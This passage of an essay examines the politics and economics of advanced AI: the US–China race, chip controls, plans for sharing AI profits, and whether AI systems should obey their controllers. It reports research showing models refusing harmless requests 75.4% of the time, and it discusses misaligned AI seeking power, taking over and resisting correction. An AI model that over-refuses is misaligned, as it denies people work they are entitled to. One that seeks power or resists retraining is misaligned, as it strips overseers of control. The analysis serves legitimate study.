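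Chinese developers have stayed closer to their American rivals than China's own chips would allow, partly because they also rent computing power abroad and use smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. New American rules in November target the rented data centres, and smuggling is also under scrutiny. If officials stopped both completely, China would lose almost two-fifths of the forecast total. They are unlikely to do so, but the American lead in models could well grow.

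VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A gap this small makes lasting dominance unlikely for now. It may also be the worst gap for cooperation, because neither country has a reason to stop competing.

### The case for a democratic lead

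Dario Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to lead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that they scale up AI quickly, protect their supply chains and keep the best chips from their adversaries. They would gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for support, until even their rivals found it better to join than to compete. Aschenbrenner feared that if a dictator got superintelligence first, he could watch everyone, replace every disloyal soldier with a robot and stay in power indefinitely.

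The fear of China controlling the leading system is worth taking seriously. Voters can remove an American president and courts can stop him, as Judge Lin did, but Xi Jinping faces neither constraint. If one of the two countries has to dominate the world, most people who care about political freedom would choose the United States.

But a democracy's AI serves the government of the day, which may not care much for the principles that justified the lead. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. The lead could therefore weaken the democratic institutions used to justify it.

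Foreigners have even less protection. The limit on mass surveillance that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon protected only Americans. In selectorate theory, foreigners aren't part of the selectorate, so an American president doesn't need their support to stay in office.

Amodei's offer to share the benefits is meant to answer this objection. But it would be worth little unless it bound later governments, and the present one hasn't shown any wish to be bound. At the summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

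So the case for democracies supports preventing a Chinese monopoly much more strongly than it supports wanting an American one. If several countries had comparable systems, neither China nor America would have a monopoly, though the countries would still have to avoid a war or an accident.

### What a race does to the odds

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to build the leading AI system. The United States might lose, which people who call for a race tend to forget. The race might cause a war. Or the United States and its rival might both lose control of the systems they build.

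War could come in several ways. Armies under pressure to react faster might leave more decisions to machines, perhaps even decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union once built a partly automated system for launching a nuclear retaliation. Governments can't count AI ability by satellite as they can missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. It would also be dangerous for either side to believe, even wrongly, that the other could use AI to destroy its missiles. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, which the two countries could already fight over.

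The third danger is the most serious, because the country that won would get nothing from a system it couldn't control. A race leaves less time for safety research and makes each side more secretive about its findings. An invented example shows why governments might race anyway. Each country values its own victory at 100 and a disaster at 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one races, the risk rises to 20%, but the racer has an 80% chance of winning if there is no disaster. If both race, their chances of winning are even again and the risk is 30%.

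| Value placed on a rival's victory | Both careful | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57 | 67 | 29 | 42 |
| 80 | 86 | 77 | 67 | 63 |

A country that thinks a rival's victory would be terrible, and values it at 20, does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival feels the same way, both race and each ends up with 42, instead of the 57 each would get if both were careful. If they value each other's victory at 80, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does. Anything that makes losing more bearable, such as a believable promise to share the benefits, therefore gives both countries less reason to race.

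Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a more general version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, the risk of disaster tends to rise when there are more competitors, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know how capable the others are. A team that can see it is narrowly behind knows what it might gain by taking fewer safety precautions.

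Aschenbrenner gave the best answer to Rendall and colleagues two years earlier: a country can give up some of its lead to work on safety only if that lead is comfortable. This is true, but it assumes that the leader would want to do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, and they also ask how America would get so far ahead without provoking the attack that everyone wants to avoid. American companies paused some of their work in 2026 because their agents had misbehaved, not because they felt safely ahead of China.

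A second answer is that restraint achieves nothing if China is racing anyway. Rendall and colleagues say that China doesn't appear to be racing to superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people linked to the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race. Their evidence is what Chinese officials say and do in public, which would look much the same if China had a secret project. They also infer that the United States hasn't been racing consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. That inference is weaker now, because the United States tightened the controls again in November, a month after their paper.

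Their most practical suggestion is to share safety research even with a rival, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that stop unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. But unlike a lock, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes an AI system obey often also makes it more useful. An American official could reasonably worry that sharing a safety method would help China deploy its models sooner.

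Neither answer refutes the warning about control, but the warning depends on how much danger a race adds. If a race adds none, neither country in the hypothetical example has any reason to hold back.

### What the United States and China have agreed

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the United States and China warn each other of serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. By the end of Xi's state visit that week, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls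 it AI.

Neither statement commits either country to restricting what it builds. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful and, if the model by Armstrong and his co-authors is right, safer than sharing information about who is ahead.

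Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major operations. A ship's defences that shoot down a missile automatically would break the first version but probably not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check that the other was keeping to it.

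The warning channel also needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He thinks an agent breaking into websites in the other country would be likely to trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI found out about July's attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, so a warning would have come late even if the channel had worked perfectly.

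聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Chinese-language report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. There appear to be no public reports of whether it took place or what happened there. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present.

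### What everyone else gets

The country that builds the best AI doesn't necessarily use it most. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 28% in the United States. The figure was around 25% across richer countries and 14% across poorer ones. Anthropic's 2025 data also show higher use of Claude in richer countries. People in Israel used it about seven times as much as the country's population would predict, and people in India about a quarter as much.

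Both companies use data from their own products, so they may miss people who use something else, and user counts don't measure what anyone gained. But for ordinary use, income, electricity, internet access and language evidently matter more than whether a country has a leading developer. A small country without one can do very well as a customer, as long as someone will sell to it.

That condition could easily fail. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let about 18 close allies buy advanced chips freely while capping sales to most other countries. The Trump administration cancelled the rule before it took effect. The new controls on overseas data centres also affect third countries, where companies may lose Chinese tenants because of a decision in Washington. Developers can also withdraw access on their own, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it stopped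 selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

A country can reduce this dependence by running open-weight models on its own computers. Many of the best ones are Chinese, though these may refuse to help with a petition. The Daily Jagran reports that Xi has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of large emerging economies, and has warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". China would gain influence and customers for its cloud companies.

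A large open-weight model is easier to download than to run. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only about thirty countries had data centres built for AI work. In most of the others, a university that wanted to run such a model would have to rent computers abroad, and would depend on a foreign cloud company instead of a foreign developer.

The profits go abroad too. A country whose firms pay an American company for AI can try to tax those payments, but small countries, and even some fairly large ones, have less bargaining power than the United States. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The model by Athey and Scott Morton suggests how costly this could become if one foreign seller had no rivals.

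*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, describes three things that richer countries could share: access to AI systems, the resources to build and run them, and part of the money they earn. Access is the cheapest to share. A developer could give a health ministry in Malawi free use of a model, but the developer or its government could withdraw it at any time. Computers are harder to take back, but they need electricity and engineers and are out of date within a few years. Money can pay for whatever a country needs most, which might well be teachers or malaria nets rather than AI.

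Actual proposals have been small. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global fund of $3 billion to help developing countries use AI, which is less than 50 cents per person in those countries. Anthropic alone took in more than five times as much in the first half of 2026.

A leading country might share more if it got something in return. Amodei compared his proposal to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty was a similar bargain, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power. But India, which never signed the treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

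A country that shares AI only through its own computers can watch for that kind of misuse and cut off any customer that attempts it. But the customer can't know whether it will also be cut off for other reasons.

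## Can the gains be shared by pledge, ownership or tax?

A country where an AI developer is based has more ways to claim part of the gains than a country that only buys from one. The developer can promise to give away some of its profits, the public can own some of its shares, or the government can tax it. Any of these would weaken retention, the condition that nothing makes an organisation pass on the gains it has captured.

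Pledges, ownership and taxes differ in who can undo them. A company's board can usually change a promise that only the company controls. A signed contract lasts as long as somebody can enforce it in court. Lawmakers can repeal a tax or spend a public fund, so both need lasting political support.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI developers sign a binding commitment to donate part of any profit so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce it. The best time to ask a company for this commitment is before it has made such a profit, because a company that thinks such a profit unlikely gives up little by signing.

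The amount a company owes depends on its profit as a share of world output, and the rate rises in steps, as with income tax. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Part of the profit | Amount in this bracket | Rate | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
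| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |

The company owes $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. It keeps at least half of every extra dollar of profit, so it always ends up with more money by earning more.

Companies with smaller profits would owe little or nothing. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts last year's world output at $118 trillion, so a company would now owe nothing on profit up to 0.1% of that, or $118 billion. If Anthropic made a profit of $600 billion a year, ten times what it might need to justify its $1.5 trillion valuation, it would owe 1% of the $482 billion above the threshold, or about $4.8 billion.

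O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to show that the expected cost of signing was low. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit, and put its expected cost at about $650 million in present value. (The same assumptions seem to give about $1 billion, which a large company could still afford.) A low expected cost also helps legally, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could reasonably expect when they agreed to it. The paper compares the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax, but nobody could have known that when he received them.

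That argument has weakened since 2019. Investors in Anthropic are now paying for a real chance of enormous profits, so its directors could no longer treat the clause as a promise about something very unlikely. No leading developer is known to have signed such a clause.

Enforcing the clause would also be difficult. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, finds that courts would probably award too little compensation if a developer broke its promise. A developer might also sell its best system to a related company that never signed. The analysis recommends that the contract forbid specific workarounds like this one, because English courts tend to interpret general duties of good faith narrowly. It also identifies a small risk that competition authorities would void the promises if many developers signed and publicly urged their rivals to do the same.

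O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a contract can't stop every company determined to break it, and that taxation might be better overall. But a campaigner needs to persuade only one company to sign, whereas a tax needs a political majority. The clause could also send money abroad, which few national taxes do.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it created a business whose first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could get up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years.

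OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, before any investor had come close to reaching it. It instead gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation's percentage falls whenever OpenAI sells new shares, but it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

Whether the nonprofit lost by the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors had put in $10 billion under the original cap and nobody else had a claim. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, investors would not reach the cap, so the nonprofit would get nothing, while a 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the stake. The cap becomes the better deal once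 payouts pass about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gained from the exchange except in the extreme case where a single company captures much of the value of AI.

American states supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow this change. Public officials therefore oversee the Foundation's shares, which they don't do for an ordinary company's promise. Little of the money has reached the public so far. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the Foundation committed $1 billion to expand its giving in 2026, less than 1% of what its shares were worth a year earlier.

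### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own scheme on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approved. The fund could donate to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whose jobs AI affects. It won't use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

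Mint puts the number of shares at 846,840,960. Investors paid $83 a share in the share sale, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). At that price, the shares were worth about $70 billion. The fund is therefore already large, but Anthropic would still owe nothing under the Windfall Clause.

The board may add up to 2% of the company's shares for each 50% rise in value. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* says the count starts from the $83 price, so the first milestone is $124.50. The next is $186.75 if "each 50%" means 50% above the previous milestone, or $166 if it means another 50% of the original price, and the gap between these two readings grows quickly with later milestones.

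| Share price | Largest stake if milestones compound | Largest stake if each adds $41.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $124.50 (1.5 times) | 7% | 7% |
| $166 (2 times) | 7% | 9% |
| $415 (5 times) | 11% | 21% |
| $830 (10 times) | 15% | 41% |

After a tenfold rise, Anthropic would be worth about $15 trillion. If no other new shares were issued, the fund could hold $2.25 trillion if the 50% rises compound, or $6.15 trillion if each is measured from the starting value. The compounding reading seems more likely, because Mint describes an addition with "each successive 50% rise".

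Anthropic's shares have risen this much before. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, so the price had risen almost fifteenfold by the public sale. Another tenfold rise would be much harder, since it would make the company worth about half of what the American economy produces in a year. The board could also decline to add anything, since additions are discretionary according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, which notes that in October Anthropic had given no maximum stake or timetable for spending.

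The fund is also less separate from Anthropic than its name suggests, because Anthropic owns all of it. When a company moves shares into its own fund, nobody outside the company becomes richer. The public benefits only when the fund gives something away, and so far no group has a right to demand that it does.

Anthropic set the fund up as a limited liability company rather than a charitable foundation. A foundation would generally have to distribute at least 5% of its assets each year, or about $3.5 billion at the $83 price. A limited liability company has no such duty and can disclose less. Boston 25 News quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, as saying the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". One advantage of the structure is that it allows payments to individuals that a charity couldn't make. Anthropic doesn't seem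 to have chosen this structure to save tax, because it can't claim a deduction until shares reach a public charity.

The public gets no say in the company either. Mowshowitz explains that the fund holds Class N shares, which carry no vote until somebody outside buys them. Anthropic's board also decides whether to enlarge the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of that board, is the closest thing the fund has to outside oversight, but the trustees would have to replace directors to change what the fund does.

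Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will serve the public good, including gifts from its founders and staff. The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, but Mint describes the pledges as non-binding. Employees can pledge shares to charities, and Anthropic matches these pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. According to UA.News, TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion, which Anthropic could match with about $53 billion.

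Once a charity owns the shares, neither the employee nor Anthropic can take them back, so a completed gift is harder to undo than the fund. The donors still choose the causes, so a clerk who loses a job to Claude may receive none of the money. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good.

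### Shares in public hands

A public wealth fund would give the public its own claim on the gains from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American one on 1 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Under his proposal, AI companies would pay a one-off 50% levy in shares (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). Sanders argues that the companies built their models from the work of writers, artists and other creators, so the public should own part of the result. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly argues that profits should be shared because the training data came from centuries of human effort.

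Sam Altman has proposed a much smaller stake, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI each giving the government 5% of their shares. Hill and Menke value these stakes at about $800 billion in total in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. The table divides the shares among roughly 340 million residents, and assumes that the fund pays out 4% of its value each year and that Sanders's levy would cover the same six companies.

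| Proposal | Value of the fund | Value per resident | Yearly dividend per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 5% | $800 billion | $2,350 | $94 |
| Sanders, 50% | $8 trillion | $23,500 | $940 |

The choice of companies matters as much as the percentage. A 50% stake in Anthropic would be worth $750 billion, nearly as much as 5% of all six companies.

Neither dividend would replace a wage. Sanders's would be close to the $1,000 that Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025. Norway's oil fund holds more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman, and the government aims to spend 3% of it a year, or about $11,700 per citizen. Hill and Menke criticise Altman's fund because it is designed to run out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while the price rose 10% a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over ten years. That would pay each resident about $410 a year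 until the shares ran out.

The Trump administration's plans are vaguer. In June Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public" and promised that the public would become very rich. He didn't say how large a stake he wanted. His government has already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and several mining and quantum computing companies. In 2025 it acquired about a tenth of Intel for $8.9 billion, or $26 per resident, which it paid using grants it had already promised.

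A levy makes the public richer at the shareholders' expense, while a fund that buys shares at the market price only swaps cash for shares. Countries without a leading developer mostly have to buy shares. Malaysia's state investment fund, Khazanah, could buy shares in Anthropic, but it would pay the same price as anyone else and gain only if the shares rose further. Britain has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI companies. The money might help some start-ups, but it comes to about £7 per resident, which is too little to pay anyone a useful dividend.

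### What a tax takes, and from whom

Governments already share in AI profits by taxing them, so they don't need a new fund to do so. The American federal tax on company profits is 21%, so the government takes $21 of every $100 in profit. If the public also owned half the company, it would have a claim on half of the remaining $79. A large public stake therefore works much like a higher profits tax, except that the public also gains when the share price rises and loses when it falls.

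A company with no close rival can't easily pass a profits tax on to its customers. The monopolist that makes $275 by checking contracts at $60 each would keep $220 after a 20% profits tax. If it raised its price to $70 to recover the tax, it would lose one of its five customers and keep only $208, so it keeps the price at $60.

A developer might avoid the tax by moving its profits abroad. It could assign the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pay that subsidiary to use them. *Extractive windfalls and profit shifting risks* (Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler, 2025) found that multinational companies in extractive industries book 18% of their profits in tax havens, although they do little real business there. Unlike a copper mine, the rights to an AI model can be moved abroad. Many governments have adopted a minimum tax of 15% to limit profit shifting, but in January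 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

A fast-growing developer may also owe little tax without hiding anything. American law now lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, so one that spends its whole profit on chips might pay no tax that year. A permanent tax on profits above a normal return would probably discourage investment less than a sudden windfall tax in response to an AI boom, because investors would know about it before committing their money.

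Governments can tax the owners of capital on their dividends, their gains on shares or their total wealth. These taxes would matter much more if Trammell and Patel are right that most income will eventually go to capital, since a government that relied on taxing wages would run short of money. An American founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes no income tax on the gain until he sells. He can borrow against the shares instead of selling them, and if he keeps them until he dies, his heirs never owe income tax on that gain. A yearly wealth tax would tax the gain sooner, but it would require valuing private companies every year, and rich people can move to avoid it. If owners respond by investing less, workers may bear part of the tax through lower wages, at least while machines still make workers more productive.

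A tax on AI use would charge for each token or take a share of each sale. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that perhaps 3% of the revenue from AI models could go to the government. Mint reports that Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Three percent of that is about $1 billion, or $3 per American.

Who bears a tax on use depends on competition. Suppose the government charges $10 for every contract that an AI system checks. Competing sellers who charge $5 make no profit, so they have to raise their price to $15. One of the ten customers stops buying, and the other nine pay $90 in tax. The monopolist charges $60, which is still its most profitable price after the tax, so it keeps that price and pays the tax itself. A real monopolist would usually pass on part of the tax. A tax on use therefore hurts customers most in markets where they already get most of the gain because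 sellers compete. Some customers could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

There is still a case for a small tax on AI use, because governments often tax a company more heavily for employing a person than for buying a machine to do the same job. The tax could narrow that gap, but it would be a poor way to tax monopoly profits.

### A government that needs AI shares to rise

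Zuckerman's main objection to a wealth fund is that it might protect AI companies from regulation and competition. If regulators delayed a dangerous model and share prices fell by 10%, Altman's fund would lose $80 billion, or about $235 per resident. Sanders's would lose ten times as much. Voters who received a dividend would notice the loss, and the companies would remind them of it. A company might offer 5% to gain this protection, and also because Congress may be less inclined to take a large stake if the public already owns a small one.

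Governments already have some interest in these companies' success, since they tax the profits and many workers' pensions hold the shares. A fund would make that interest larger and more visible. The simplest remedy is for the government to buy funds that track the whole stock market, which Hill and Menke favour partly so that it won't interfere in individual companies. The state would then gain less from favouring an AI developer over the businesses that buy from it.

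Voting rights are a separate problem because they could give the government control of the company. If the Pentagon had owned half of Anthropic with full voting rights, it might have settled their dispute by replacing the directors, and Claude's two limits would probably have been removed. A public stake without votes would have given the government a financial reason not to blacklist the company, but no new way to control it. Non-voting shares are safer if the aim is to share money, though they give the public no additional say over the company.

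### If the shares fall, or the fund is raided

AI shares could lose much of their value. KRCU reports that the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, had fallen more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's first day of trading. Such losses matter less if the fund exists to help people who lose their jobs to AI, because if AI disappoints, the shares fall but fewer people need the money.

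In a worse case, AI works extremely well but its developers still make little profit. Competition could push prices down to cost while many workers lose their jobs, and a fund of developers' shares would then pay almost nothing just when people needed it. The gains would go to customers and to companies in other industries. A fund that owned shares across the whole market would capture more of those gains, and so would ordinary taxes on income and spending.

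Hill and Menke's own plan has a different weakness. The government would borrow $200 billion a month for ten years, $24 trillion in all, to buy shares. Hill and Menke expect the shares to return 10% a year and the debt to cost about 4.5%. If the shares returned less than the interest on the debt, taxpayers would have to cover the difference, quite possibly in a recession.

Governments also take money from funds that are doing well. *The Political Economy of Natural Resource Funds* (2007) describes governments changing the rules or emptying funds when they wanted to spend more. Chad agreed to set aside oil money for future generations as a condition of World Bank finance, then abolished that fund in 2006. Norway's fund has lasted, although the legal limits on its government are very weak by comparison. Good rules evidently matter less than a government that wants to keep them and voters who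 would notice if it broke them.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the yearly payment. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for dividends, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Anyone designing an AI fund should therefore decide whether the law will protect the shares, the payments or both.

### Money without power

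Public support for a guaranteed income depends on how the question is asked. In 2017, 60% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they would favour one if machines could do most human jobs. When Pew asked in 2020 about paying every adult $1,000 a month, without mentioning machines, 45% were in favour and 54% against. Neither survey asked about owning shares in AI companies, so they give only a rough idea of how much support a public fund would get. But they suggest that support could grow if people saw AI replacing workers.

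Waiting to create a fund until workers are no longer needed might be a mistake, because they would then have less bargaining power. A fund created now would have defenders by then, as Alaska's does. People who already receive a payment will fight to keep it, and a politician who wants to cut it has to publicly take money from them. Their resistance would help protect the fund while elections still decide who governs, but it would do little against a ruler who could keep power without elections.

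The government could instead give the shares to citizens directly, since taking property from millions of people is harder than cutting a budget. But in the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many quickly sold theirs for very little to buyers who understood their value better. A rule against selling would prevent this, though people who badly needed the money would have to wait for dividends.

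A large transfer of wealth can leave control unchanged. At Anthropic, each founder can sell or give away 98% of the shares they held at the public sale and still keep their vote in the founders' controlling block. The founders could therefore fulfil all their charitable pledges and still hold a majority in most shareholder votes.

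## Should an AI system serve anyone other than its controller?

A controller who gives away all the profits from an AI system still decides what the system does. If the system obeys every order, the only limits on its use are the controller's conscience and whatever other people can enforce. Developers could train the system to refuse some orders, but someone would have to choose which, and a system that refuses orders is harder to correct if they choose badly.

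### Misalignment or misuse

Better alignment might make an AI system less likely to take control from humanity but more likely to help the people who run it dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) develop this worry in *Misalignment or misuse?*, building on a 2023 argument by the philosopher Simon Friederich. They imagine an artificial general intelligence that pursues goals and is capable enough to dominate humanity. If its goals differ from those its designers intended, it has a reason to gather power, which helps with almost any goal, and it might take control away from people. A system that shares the goals of the people who run it will instead help them dominate others whenever they want to. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing something else, so research that makes AI obedient also makes it more useful to dictators.

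The first danger isn't certain. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power needn't serve a goal better than moderate power, and that trying to seize it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to people, and that more power always helps with some goals, such as producing as much pleasure as possible. But this reply depends on how superior the system is, because one that might lose a fight with its developer has a good reason to settle for less power.

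An AI system might be a set of habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, rather than a planner with one overriding goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still expect capable systems to plan, because planning is useful for so many kinds of task. They add that habits learned because they are useful could include seeking power. They claim only that the argument is credible on current evidence.

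### Aligned with whom, and for how long?

Friederich thinks the second danger follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because a developer could in principle align a system with everyone whose interests count morally, and that system would not ignore any of their interests.

Alignment can also be partial. A system might share enough of its developer's goals not to seize power, yet follow orders too unreliably to run a dictatorship. Another might be dangerous if left alone and obey just well enough to help someone build a terrible weapon.

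It also matters how long a system's goals stay matched to its controller's. Suppose a developer trains a system in 2030 to share its board's respect for elections, and in 2035 the board decides to cancel one. A statically aligned system still has its 2030 goals and won't help, while a dynamically aligned system, whose goals have changed with the board's, will. But if the board had instead realised that one of its 2030 goals was a mistake, the static system would still pursue that goal.

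The dilemma can be avoided in theory, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that today's methods will avoid it. Developers mostly align models by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer, and the same method works for almost any preference. In 2022, when Anthropic published its method of training models on written principles, it acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Even if a system protects everyone's interests, someone with the power to retrain it can therefore make it serve other aims.

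The dilemma is a tradeoff whose size depends on who can access the model. Some measures, such as slowing a race between developers, reduce both dangers.

### Full obedience to a lawful controller

Under the simplest rule, an AI system would do whatever its lawful controller orders, and the law would restrain the people who give the orders, as it does people who own trucks or rifles. Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, sets out the case for this view in *The Dictatorship Eval*, although he only half agrees with it. He notes that a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an honest official or a censor, and the model usually can't tell which. If models refused everything that might be sinister, they would be useless for most government work.

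Full obedience also makes mistakes easier to fix. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if people can correct or retrain it without it resisting. A system with no aims apart from its controller's has no reason to resist when the controller changes its instructions.

The law restrains an AI system's controller only as long as it is enforced by people who could refuse an illegal order. The person who lawfully controls obedient machines is also the person best placed to break the law with them, since they already follow that person's orders.

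The system would also still have to make some difficult judgements under this rule. During the four days when OpenAI's staff and investors fought Sam Altman's dismissal, an agent instructed to obey the company's lawful chief executive would have had to work out who that was.

### Obedience within the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues, proposes that AI agents in settings such as government should be loyal to their principals but refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law for them. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever it suited their principals. Armies similarly require soldiers to refuse obviously criminal orders.

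The great advantage of this rule is that legislatures and courts set the limits. A company only has to train the agent to respect them, and a government could test agents for this and refuse to use any that fail.

However, a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. A law-following system might have objected to how the act passed, because the government had arrested Communist deputies beforehand and stormtroopers intimidated the rest. But once the system accepted the act as valid, it would have carried out much of what followed. In a country that is already a dictatorship, a law-following system makes the regime's laws easier to enforce.

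Current models also tend to follow rules whether or not the rules deserve it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help people get round rules that were imposed by an illegitimate authority, were unjust or absurd, or had a justified exception in the case at hand. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even though the requests posed no separate danger. They discussed why the rule shouldn't apply in 57.5% of cases, so they often refused despite having discussed a reason to help. A law-following agent wouldn't have to respect every silly rule, but it would be poor protection against warlords if it couldn't treat their decrees differently from a constitution.

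### Refusing to help anyone seize power

Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, whether or not the law forbids it. Those who seized power in the past needed help from many people, who could refuse, so the constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands".

To judge whether a gain in power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people widely accept the method as fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that power, and whether anyone is hiding what they are doing. By these criteria, it is clearly legitimate for a party to win an election by campaigning hard, but not for a president to secretly plan to ignore the result. Claude should always refuse to help with the most extreme attempts to seize control of a society, and shouldn't reconsider however good the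 arguments seem.

Claude may refuse openly, but Anthropic doesn't want it to lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. A system that only withholds its help takes no power for itself, so the clause is meant to reduce the risk of misuse without increasing the risk of an AI takeover.

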